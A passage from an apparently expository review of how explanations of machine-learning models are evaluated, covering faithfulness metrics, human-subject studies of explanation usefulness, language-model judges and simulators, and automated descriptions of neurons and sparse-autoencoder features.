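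Adversary reactivity also rests on the questionable assumption that a faithfulness metric should give lower scores when a network's weights are scrambled. The scrambled network makes bad predictions, but an explanation can still describe accurately how it makes them. Deleting features one at a time shows their effect on a useless model just as well as on a good one. A valid faithfulness metric should give such an explanation a high score, which MetaQuantus would count as a failure. A low reactivity score is therefore weaker evidence against a faithfulness metric than a ranking that changes after imperceptible noise.

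### Three parts of a faithfulness metric

So far, disagreement between metrics has looked like evidence that some of them are faulty. Shanklin and colleagues offer a different interpretation. They break a faithfulness metric into three parts:

- the *comparison*, which determines the changed inputs that the program sets against the original;
- the *assessment*, which determines what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
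- the *aggregation*, which combines the assessments into one number.

The eight metrics in their common notation are built from these parts, and each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Metric | Comparison | Assessment (what counts in favour) | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attribution predicts the fall in the score closely | Mean |
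| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Larger attribution sums go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | A large fall | Single value |
| AOPC | Top features replaced step by step | A large fall | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise in the top features | A large change, up or down | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A small fall | Single value |
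| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | A high score | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise in all other features | A small change, up or down | Mean |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC both give a higher score when the model's output falls further, and they differ mainly in which inputs they compare. ROAR doesn't fit the table's scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

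Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model shows that metrics can disagree even if every calculation is perfect. Each feature is either on or off, and the model's score is 20 with all four on. Switching off each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows three attributions for this output. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions.

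| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but its top two features alone give a score of only 1 out of 20, because the first feature does little without the last two. The calculation involves no random draws, so repeating it would give the same numbers. Switching on another feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't strange.

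### Why the metrics disagree

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement:

- *Rival concepts.* People may disagree about what faithfulness is. One might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, while another might only require the output to change when the highlighted features disappear.
- *Different specifications.* People may agree that an explanation has to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but test different claims about that behaviour.
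- *Measurement error.* People may agree on exactly what to measure and use procedures that miss it by different amounts.

They argue that the best explanation for the disagreement among the eight metrics is that the metrics test different claims. If so, researchers should ask which claim matters for the explanation's use, for example in a letter that tells someone why a bank refused them a loan. If the disagreement came from measurement error instead, researchers should look for the most accurate metric and drop the rest.

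Other researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote two studies from 2025. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover found that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for neural networks that process graphs.

Shanklin and colleagues give three arguments of unequal strength for their diagnosis. To rule out measurement error, they point out that the rebuilt metrics match the originals exactly, and conclude that the metrics define different quantities. But two metrics can define different quantities and still be attempts to measure the same property, and one can be worse at it than the other. A mercury thermometer measures the length of a column and an electronic one measures resistance, but both are used to measure temperature.

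They try to rule out rival concepts by observing that all eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and changed inputs. But their framework admits only metrics that do this, so the table could not have included a metric that traced the model's internal computation, which would be based on a rival concept. They do limit their conclusion to metrics within the framework's scope.

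The last argument is the most convincing and doesn't depend on the table. An explanation can be judged accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and neither a rationale nor an attribution does. Someone has to choose the claim to test, so even flawless metrics would disagree when they test different claims.

This explains disagreement between metrics, but much of the evidence for unreliability concerns a single metric. When noise of 0.001 per pixel changes the ranking that faithfulness correlation produces, the claim under test hasn't changed. The replacement value is a borderline case, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that it can count as either specification or measurement error. In a loan decision, the reference income is part of the question. But someone looking at a heat map of a frog probably doesn't care whether the deleted pixels turn grey or take random colours, so a ranking that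 depends on that choice is a problem with the metric.

The meaning of the edge detector's success in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment depends on what the score is supposed to show. The edge map may be right that the model can do without the low-ranked pixels. But if the score is supposed to show that a method has captured how the model works, the result is a serious failure of validity, because the edge detector doesn't use the model at all.

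Both diagnoses can therefore be true. To check for unreliability, a researcher can rerun the same metric with new random draws and tiny changes to the input. If the ranking of the methods changes, the metric can't reliably rank them, whatever claim it tests. If each metric gives a stable ranking but the rankings conflict, the researcher has to decide what the explanation is for. In the four-feature example, someone who wants to predict the effect of changing one feature should choose A. B suits someone who wants the two features that preserve as much of the score as possible, and C suits someone who wants the two whose removal lowers the score most.

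## Experiments that compare scores with what people understand

In the four-feature example, attribution A predicts exactly how far the model's score falls when someone switches off one feature. A person who reads A may still predict badly, because people misread or ignore explanations. Researchers have to run experiments with people to find out how well they understand an explanation. If researchers also score the same explanations with computed metrics, they can check whether better scores go with better understanding.

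### Predictions, decisions and ratings

Suppose the newsgroup classifier labels a post about Christianity as "atheism" because it contains the word "Posting". In forward simulation, a participant studies explanations of the classifier's outputs for other posts, then predicts its output for this one. The right answer is "atheism", even though the post is about Christianity, because the score is how often people's predictions match the model's output. Researchers could instead show her the classifier's output with an explanation and ask what the post is about. The right answer is then "Christianity", and the score is the accuracy of the person and model together. They could also ask her to rate how well she understands the classifier from 1 to 5.

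All three methods produce numbers, but a rating has no right answer. It records the participant's impression, and she could give a five after getting both of the other questions wrong.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes forward simulation as a shift from faithfulness to usefulness, where an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets someone reproduce the model's behaviour on new inputs. In a variant called *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input.

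For ratings, many researchers borrow from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Users state how far they agree that an explanation is satisfying, has sufficient detail, seems complete, helps with their goals and so on. To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. For k statements, the formula is:

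α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Alpha is high when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, so it is evidence of reliability but not of validity.

Finally, eight volunteers rated good explanations written by experts and deliberately bad ones that were sparse and contained errors. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, with a p-value just under 0.08. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but a sample of eight is weak evidence for that. None of these checks tested whether satisfied users understand the system. The paper's model of how explanations work includes the hypothesis that satisfying explanations lead to better understanding.

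### Can people predict the model?

People can score well on a poorly designed simulation test without understanding the model. For example, LIME's explanations can include the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees one during the test can read off the answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the subject can also score 90% by giving the true answer every time.

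Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a test to prevent this. They tested participants on different inputs from the ones they explained, and they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs. Participants had to answer every question. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output for new inputs. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. Hase and Bansal measured the change in accuracy.

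Hase and Bansal tested how well 32 students could predict the outputs of two models. One classified movie reviews, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared five explanation methods, including LIME, prototypes (similar stored examples), and a composite of several methods. LIME raised the students' accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points (plus or minus 8.8). Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points (plus or minus 8.6) when students predicted the output for an altered input, a task called counterfactual simulation. The other 18 comparisons in the two main tables showed no clear improvement.

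Even the two successes may be due to chance. If no method worked, 20 comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce one false positive on average. The failures are also inconclusive, because with margins of error of about ten points, the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain of five points.

One of the test items shows how an explanation can be accurate and still not help. The model had classified a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output, returned the single word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet", and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule applies only to reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave participants no information about the edited one. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were right.

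Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the composite got the highest ratings. But on the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings were of little use for telling which explanations had helped. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove there is no relationship.

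When people see the same examples first without explanations and then with them, they may improve simply because they had a second look. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by giving each condition to different people. The study collected data from 1,150 online participants in three tasks. In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph. The second used leaves that non-experts find hard to classify. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified.

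Participants studied images with the network's output and a heat map, then predicted the output for new images without a heat map. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The table shows the results over three rounds of training. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, and occlusion covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. The last row is a control, a map of the eye-catching parts of the image that does not depend on the network.

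| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM was the most useful method for the husky and wolf images and the least useful for ImageNet, where no method helped. None of the faithfulness metrics Colin and colleagues tested predicted when a method would be useful. Measures of how complex a map looks were better predictors. This makes sense if people have to understand an explanation before its accuracy can help them.

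### When ratings point the wrong way

Forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, which they may not do when making a decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared forward simulation with decision-making in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that decided whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its decisions with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

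In one experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. They did equally well whether the explanation used pictures or lists of ingredients, but 62% preferred the AI with pictures and 58% trusted it more. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI with lists of ingredients and 65% trusted it more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer more often with pictures (63% of the time) than with ingredients (48%).

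The experiments differed in their explanations as well as their tasks, since the explanations in the decision task also mentioned the AI's recommendation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The accuracy of a person and model working together is the measure closest to what matters in practice, but it also needs careful interpretation. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. The explanations helped, but someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 75%.

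Which kind of explanation works better may also depend on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI was right, people scored 78% with pictures and 81% with ingredients, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures imply overall scores with this AI of about 74% with pictures and 73% with ingredients. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would score about 77% with pictures and 79% with ingredients.

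Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people avoid mental effort when a task allows it. In a third study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the pictures, the same preference as in the prediction task. Speaking may have made them think harder about the explanations. If so, think-aloud sessions can change the behaviour researchers want to observe. But these participants were mostly graduate students rather than online workers, which could also explain the difference.

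*Beyond Satisfaction* tests more directly whether ratings differ between useful and empty explanations. Shymanski and colleagues had 189 people learn to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension. A third received useful explanations, a third empty ones that restated known facts, and a third none. In the test that followed, the average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was significant, but the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

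Two of the three statements behind that rating were about enjoyment, so it isn't surprising that the rating didn't reflect a difference in understanding. People who rated the explanations as more helpful did tend to make smaller errors (r = −0.32). But they saw their errors during the test and gave their ratings afterwards, so they may have been judging their own results rather than the explanations.

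### Heat maps with errors of known size

Heat maps from two real methods differ in more than faithfulness. One may be blurrier or cover more of the picture, and either difference could affect how well people do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore made their own heat maps for *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varying only their correctness.

The researchers used synthetic time series, drawn as wavy lines of 200 points. Each line was a random walk with either a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) added to a stretch of 30 points. The random walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so people couldn't easily tell which stretch mattered. A heat map marked that stretch but didn't show whether it contained a peak or a valley. There was no trained model. The "AI" always gave the right class, so the researchers knew the correct explanation.

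The researchers shifted the marked area sideways to make a map less correct. In a map that was 70% correct, for example, 70% of the marked area covered the right stretch and 30% covered the points next to it. Each of the 200 participants saw maps at one level: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They made 20 practice predictions, with feedback after each one, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Someone who guessed would get half of the predictions right on average. Afterwards, participants described the rule they thought the AI used, and two researchers coded the answers.

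| Correctness of the heat maps | Mean prediction accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | .237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | .179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | .131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | .125 | 2 of 48 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons in advance. For each, they tested whether accuracy was lower with the less correct maps, and whether the data ruled out a drop of .10 (two of the 20 test predictions) or more. Without the second test, they could not have distinguished a negligible difference from one that the experiment was too small to detect.

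Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was .066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of .148 to a gain of .017. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. The estimated drop was .019, and the data ruled out a drop of .10.

Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors do no more harm. That may be right, but the similar results at 70% and 55% are weak evidence for it. At 70%, people's accuracy was already so close to chance that it could fall by .10 only if the maps led them to do worse than guessing. An easier task might have shown more harm at 55% than at 70%.

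Participants' scores were also split, which the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others were near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the maps, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Even with fully correct maps, only 14 of 51 people named the right rule. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 named it, while nine named a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some of those 11 may have learned to respond to the shape under the marked area without being able to put it into words. Others may have had a wrong idea that still led to correct predictions. A good forward simulation score is therefore evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show what the person has understood.

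Participants also rated five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale, which Baer and colleagues consider widely used but not properly validated. When the maps were fully correct, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the maps were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although people in that group predicted little better than chance.

With all four groups combined, no rating had a correlation above .24 with prediction accuracy. The correlations were .28 to .43 in the group with fully correct maps and mostly near zero in the other groups. Baer and colleagues suggest that ratings may be informative only when explanations are correct.

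Chance could explain part of this pattern. If everyone in a group guessed on all 20 questions, their accuracies would still have a standard deviation of about .11 (√(0.5 × 0.5/20)). The standard deviations in the groups with 70% and 55% correct maps were .131 and .125, so most of the differences between people in those groups could have been luck, which no rating can predict. The group with 85% correct maps is more informative because its accuracies varied more (.179), yet most of the ratings still had almost no relation to them.

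The experiment covers only one kind of explanation and one simple rule. Every participant saw a heat map, so the results can't show whether the maps at 55% were worse than no map. The measure of correctness, overlap with a known area, also differs from the deletion metrics that researchers often use with real models.

### Seven metrics for counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations have their own metrics. A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives a different output for the changed input. Most other metrics measure how the changed input relates to the original and to the data. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven counterfactual metrics with people's ratings.

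| Metric | Calculation | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of changed features | Many changes |
| Proximity | Sum of the sizes of the changes | Large changes |
| Closeness | Average distance to the five nearest training examples | Unlike real cases |
| Diversity | Average independence of the changed features from one another | The changes concern unrelated things |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class from the model × probability from a second model | Both models accept the new class |
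| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class | A typical member of its new class |
| Completeness | Share of the five most important features' SHAP scores that belongs to changed features | The changes affect what matters to the model |

For instance, if a counterfactual changes two features by 0.3 and 0.1, its sparsity is 2 and its proximity is 0.4. If the two models put the probability of the new class at 0.9 and 0.8, the oracle score is 0.72. The first three metrics have misleading names, because a high score means the counterfactual is *less* sparse, proximate or close.

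Liedeker and colleagues selected 85 valid counterfactuals: 30 about whether a mushroom is edible, 30 about obesity levels and 25 about heart disease. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them, so each counterfactual got about 24 ratings. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying.

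The answers to the five questions were so similar that Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score. In Baer and colleagues' data, the five ratings also correlated with one another, at .65 to .83. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, found that ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust rose and fell together too. People may form one general impression and give it as the answer to every question, in which case the rating scales are less separate than their names suggest.

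Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the quality score (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), and it accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size. The results for the three datasets were very different:

- For mushrooms, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness had negative correlations with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64.
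- For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness had positive correlations with several ratings, from 0.37 to 0.52.
- For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

It's unclear which of these results support the metrics. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a low number is a favourable rating. Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing the scale, yet they take the negative correlations for mushrooms to mean that people prefer fewer and smaller changes. On the original scale, these correlations would mean that people prefer more and larger changes, and a high trust score would go with worse ratings. At least the table of mean ratings seems to use the original scale. Understandability averaged 1.87, which would be surprisingly bad for a simple table of highlighted changes if 4 were the best rating.

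The direction of the scale doesn't affect the sizes of the correlations or the difference in sign between datasets. Diversity correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, so people liked diverse changes in one dataset and disliked them in the other.

Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven metrics. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average rating, and negative for anything worse. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the most successful type of model. In the case they show in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination reached 0.33. That result is likely partly due to luck, because it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations.

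With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or more, so it could easily have missed moderate ones. If the observed correlation among 25 explanations is 0.1, the true one could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues reply that a metric would need a strong correlation to replace human judgement, and that correlations below 0.3 have little practical value. This is reasonable for deciding whether metrics can replace people, but the study doesn't establish whether some of the metrics are moderately informative.

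### Poor metrics or different properties

Metric scores are often only weakly related to results from people. Baer and colleagues cite an image classification experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between metrics and the accuracy of people working with a model. They also cite Kares and colleagues, who compared three kinds of saliency map using ratings, tests of understanding and computed metrics. The best method differed by type of evaluation.

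One reading is that the metrics are poor. Some of them give unstable rankings even without people involved, and noise in either measure weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human measure)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.3. The participants in these experiments also add noise. Liedeker and colleagues report low agreement between individual raters and modest reliability even for their average ratings.

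Another reading is that faithfulness and understanding are different things. Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all a network's parameters would be a completely faithful explanation that nobody could use. Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional system, which highlights commas when the model is wrong, helps people without being faithful. A metric could therefore measure faithfulness perfectly and still correlate weakly with understanding.

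Baer and colleagues' experiment supports the second reading. They controlled how correct the maps were, so a faulty metric cannot explain why more than half of the people with perfect maps still failed to predict well. Faithfulness still matters, since nobody did well once 30% of the marked area was in the wrong place. Baer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which deliberately wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds.

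Colin and colleagues didn't know how faithful each map was, so both readings of their results remain possible. The metrics may have failed to measure faithfulness, or they may have measured it well while how much people learned depended on the maps' appearance. Liedeker and colleagues' results provide little evidence for either reading, because all 85 counterfactuals were valid, and so true of the model, and the participants gave impressions rather than predictions.

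A weak correlation with people's performance is therefore a reason not to substitute a faithfulness metric for a test with people, but it is not enough reason to reject the metric. To find out whether the metric is poor or the explanations don't help people understand the model, researchers could train a model whose workings they know, make explanations with errors of known size, compute the metric, and have people predict the model's output. If the metric failed to detect the known errors, it would be a poor metric. If it detected them but people did no better with the higher-scoring explanations, the problem would be that more faithful explanations did not improve people's understanding.

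In the study by Baer and colleagues, a correct map was right about both the AI and the task. They propose another experiment in which the model is sometimes wrong. When a model identifies wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow, and it's not yet clear how many people would notice that the map accurately shows the model's mistake.

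## Scores given by language models acting as judges or simulated users

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with language models, which act as either judges or simulated users. The two uses look alike because in both a model reads an explanation and the result is a number.

Suppose the explanation is that the newsgroup classifier labelled a post "atheism" because of the word "Posting". In a *rating*, the researcher asks a language model to score how clear or informative the explanation is, say from 1 to 5. The score is the language model's judgement, and the researcher does not run the classifier. In a *simulation*, the language model uses the explanation to predict the classifier's behaviour, for instance that it would label the post "Christian" without "Posting". The researcher then deletes the word, runs the classifier and checks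 the prediction. This is forward simulation with a language model as the participant.

A well-written false explanation can easily get a high rating from a judge. It is less likely to score well with a simulated user, because the user's predictions are checked against the classifier's actual outputs.

### Both scores for the same explanations

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the same explanations with both ratings and simulation. In agentic XAI, a language model chooses explanation tools such as SHAP, runs them and uses the results to write an answer in ordinary language. In the paper's method, FAX, the language model also splits its draft answer into claims, tests the doubtful ones by changing the input and running the model being explained, and removes or rewrites those that fail.

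The models being explained are three policies (programs that choose actions) for Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. Training rewarded one policy for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalized the third for attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a moment in the game and a question such as "Why does the model collect wood?"

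Simulation accuracy works as follows:

1. A language model, the evaluator, reads the game state, the question and the explanation.
2. It writes five tests. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, a change to the game state, and the action the policy should then take if the claim is true.
3. A program makes each change and runs the policy.
4. The score is the share of the five predictions that match the policy's action.

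For example, the explanation might be that the policy collects wood because it has none. The evaluator could add six pieces of wood to the inventory and predict that the policy will move left, towards some stone. The prediction is correct if the policy moves left and wrong if it moves up or keeps collecting wood. Two correct predictions out of five give a score of 0.4.

For *informativeness*, the same evaluator rates from 1 to 5 how well the explanation would help a user predict the policy's actions in new situations. The evaluator is told to ignore whether the explanation is factually correct. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the evaluator gives each one. This average x is then rescaled to (x − 1)/4, so 4.6 becomes 0.9.

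| Method | Simulation accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several XAI tools | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Language model without XAI tools | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Language model with tools, claims not tested | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.90 |

Testing the claims raised simulation accuracy from 0.17 to 0.46, but informativeness stayed at 0.90. Someone who had only the ratings would have concluded that testing didn't help.

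FAX also rewrites its draft, and rewriting alone could have improved the answers. To check this, Kim and colleagues had the language model reflect on the same drafts and rewrite them without testing any claims. These rewrites made almost no difference. FAX scored 0.22 higher than this version on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.28) and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

### What a score of 0.46 means

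Kim and colleagues report informativeness alongside simulation accuracy because the evaluator bases its tests on each explanation's own claims. An explanation that makes one simple claim may lead to five easy tests, while one that describes a whole strategy may lead to harder ones. Simulation accuracy measures how often the explanation's implications hold, and informativeness is supposed to measure how much the explanation covers. Informativeness is a weak safeguard, though, because false general rules can raise it. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a set of test situations that is the same for every explanation.

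They also warn that 0.46 is not the share of true statements in FAX's explanations. The evaluator has to predict one exact action from each claim, and it can predict the wrong action even if the claim is true. For example, a policy that is heading for a diamond might go up to get around a lake when the evaluator predicted left. A false claim can also lead to a correct prediction by luck, and some of the evaluator's changes to the game may be invalid.

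The score also depends on the evaluator. When the same evaluator scored the same FAX explanations again with new tests, it gave them 0.40. A smaller evaluator gave them 0.28. The explanations hadn't changed, so the share of true statements in them was the same. FAX ranked first each time, which is why Kim and colleagues use the score to compare methods under one protocol.

Even the comparison may favour FAX somewhat. FAX tests claims by editing the game state, and the evaluator's tests use the same editing tool. If an explanation reports what the policy did after an edit, the evaluator can reuse that edit as a test whose answer the explanation already gives. Kim and colleagues counted such copied tests at 0.3 of their value in experiments on tabular data, but they describe no such reduction for Crafter. They also acknowledge that they didn't give a rival method the same number of extra queries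 to the policy.

Another problem in the tabular experiments is that a language model can predict a classifier's behaviour without learning anything from the explanation. The classifiers predicted diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. The language model's prediction was correct if the classifier's probability moved in the expected direction, so guessing would score about 0.5. The language model without XAI tools had the highest score, 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX. It could guess that higher glucose makes a diabetes prediction more likely, which is true of most classifiers trained on such data.

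Kim and colleagues then removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it. The score without tools fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text, while FAX scored 0.71. Most of the fall came from the reoffending data, and the score for diabetes rose. The experiment shows that prior knowledge can inflate simulation scores, but it doesn't measure by how much.

### Descriptions of neurons

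Researchers also use simulation to score descriptions of a model's parts. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron based on texts and the neuron's activations on them. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

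Suppose a neuron's activations on "She played the violin" are 0, 4, 0 and 8. From the description "musical instruments", a language model might predict 0, 2, 0 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.95. From the description "verbs", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.17.

Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI suggested that some neurons represent many concepts, or concepts that people have no words for. Even a high-scoring description identifies only which texts activate a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

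*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly. It checked whether a neuron activates on all texts that mention the described concept and on no others, and whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy".

### Current practice with learned features

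Much recent work describes learned features instead of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns, chosen from a collection that often contains tens of thousands. These patterns are the learned features, and researchers hope each has one meaning.

Predicting an activation for every word takes a lot of computation, so researchers now usually ask yes-or-no questions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two such tests. In *detection*, a language model reads the feature's description and picks out the texts that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some words in the texts are marked, and the language model decides whether those words activate the feature.

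*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used a typical version of detection. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 of the texts that activated it most strongly. A separate copy then read the description and 100 texts, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not. The score was the share of texts it classified correctly, so guessing would give about 0.5.

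Other papers use different scores. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) checks each description on four passages that activate the feature and four that don't. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a language model predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. *ScopeSAE* (2026) gives GPT-4o the texts that most strongly activate a feature and asks for a description and a score according to a rubric.

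| Paper | What the language model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Predicts which of 100 texts activate the feature | Share correct |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | Decides which of 8 passages match the description | Harmonic mean of the shares correct for active and inactive passages |
| *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* | Predicts the level of activation in 50 documents | Rank correlation |
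| *ScopeSAE* | Describes the feature and scores it by a rubric | Average score |

The "interpretability score" in *ScopeSAE* is a rating that GPT-4o gives in the same answer as the description. GPT-4o makes no prediction that could turn out wrong.

The harmonic mean penalizes descriptions that match everything. If a description matches all four active passages and excludes two of the four inactive ones, the score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. A description such as "any text" excludes none of the inactive passages and scores 0, although half of the passages are classified correctly.

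### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* whether such scores can identify the right description. In their example, a neuron activates on pictures of pets. The test set has two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Share of activating pictures that match it | Share of matching pictures that activate the neuron | Intersection over union |
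|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher can't tell "pet" from "animal" by looking only at the pictures that activate the neuron, or "pet" from "dog" by looking only at pictures that match the description. Intersection over union gives "pet" the best score because it penalizes both descriptions that are too broad and descriptions that are too narrow.

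Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for metrics. One makes a correct description too narrow by deleting half of its labels at random, and the other makes it too broad by adding labels. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of 18 metrics passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when calculated on a sample of the most activating inputs plus some random ones, a common way to save money.

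Tests with 50 activating and 50 random texts may have a similar weakness. Suppose a feature activates only on texts about dogs, which make up 0.1% of all texts, and its description is "animals", which fits 2%. The description fits all 50 activating texts and probably only one of the 50 random ones, so it scores about 0.99, even though only one in twenty texts about animals activates the feature. A better test would include texts about cats and horses.

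### Features of random networks

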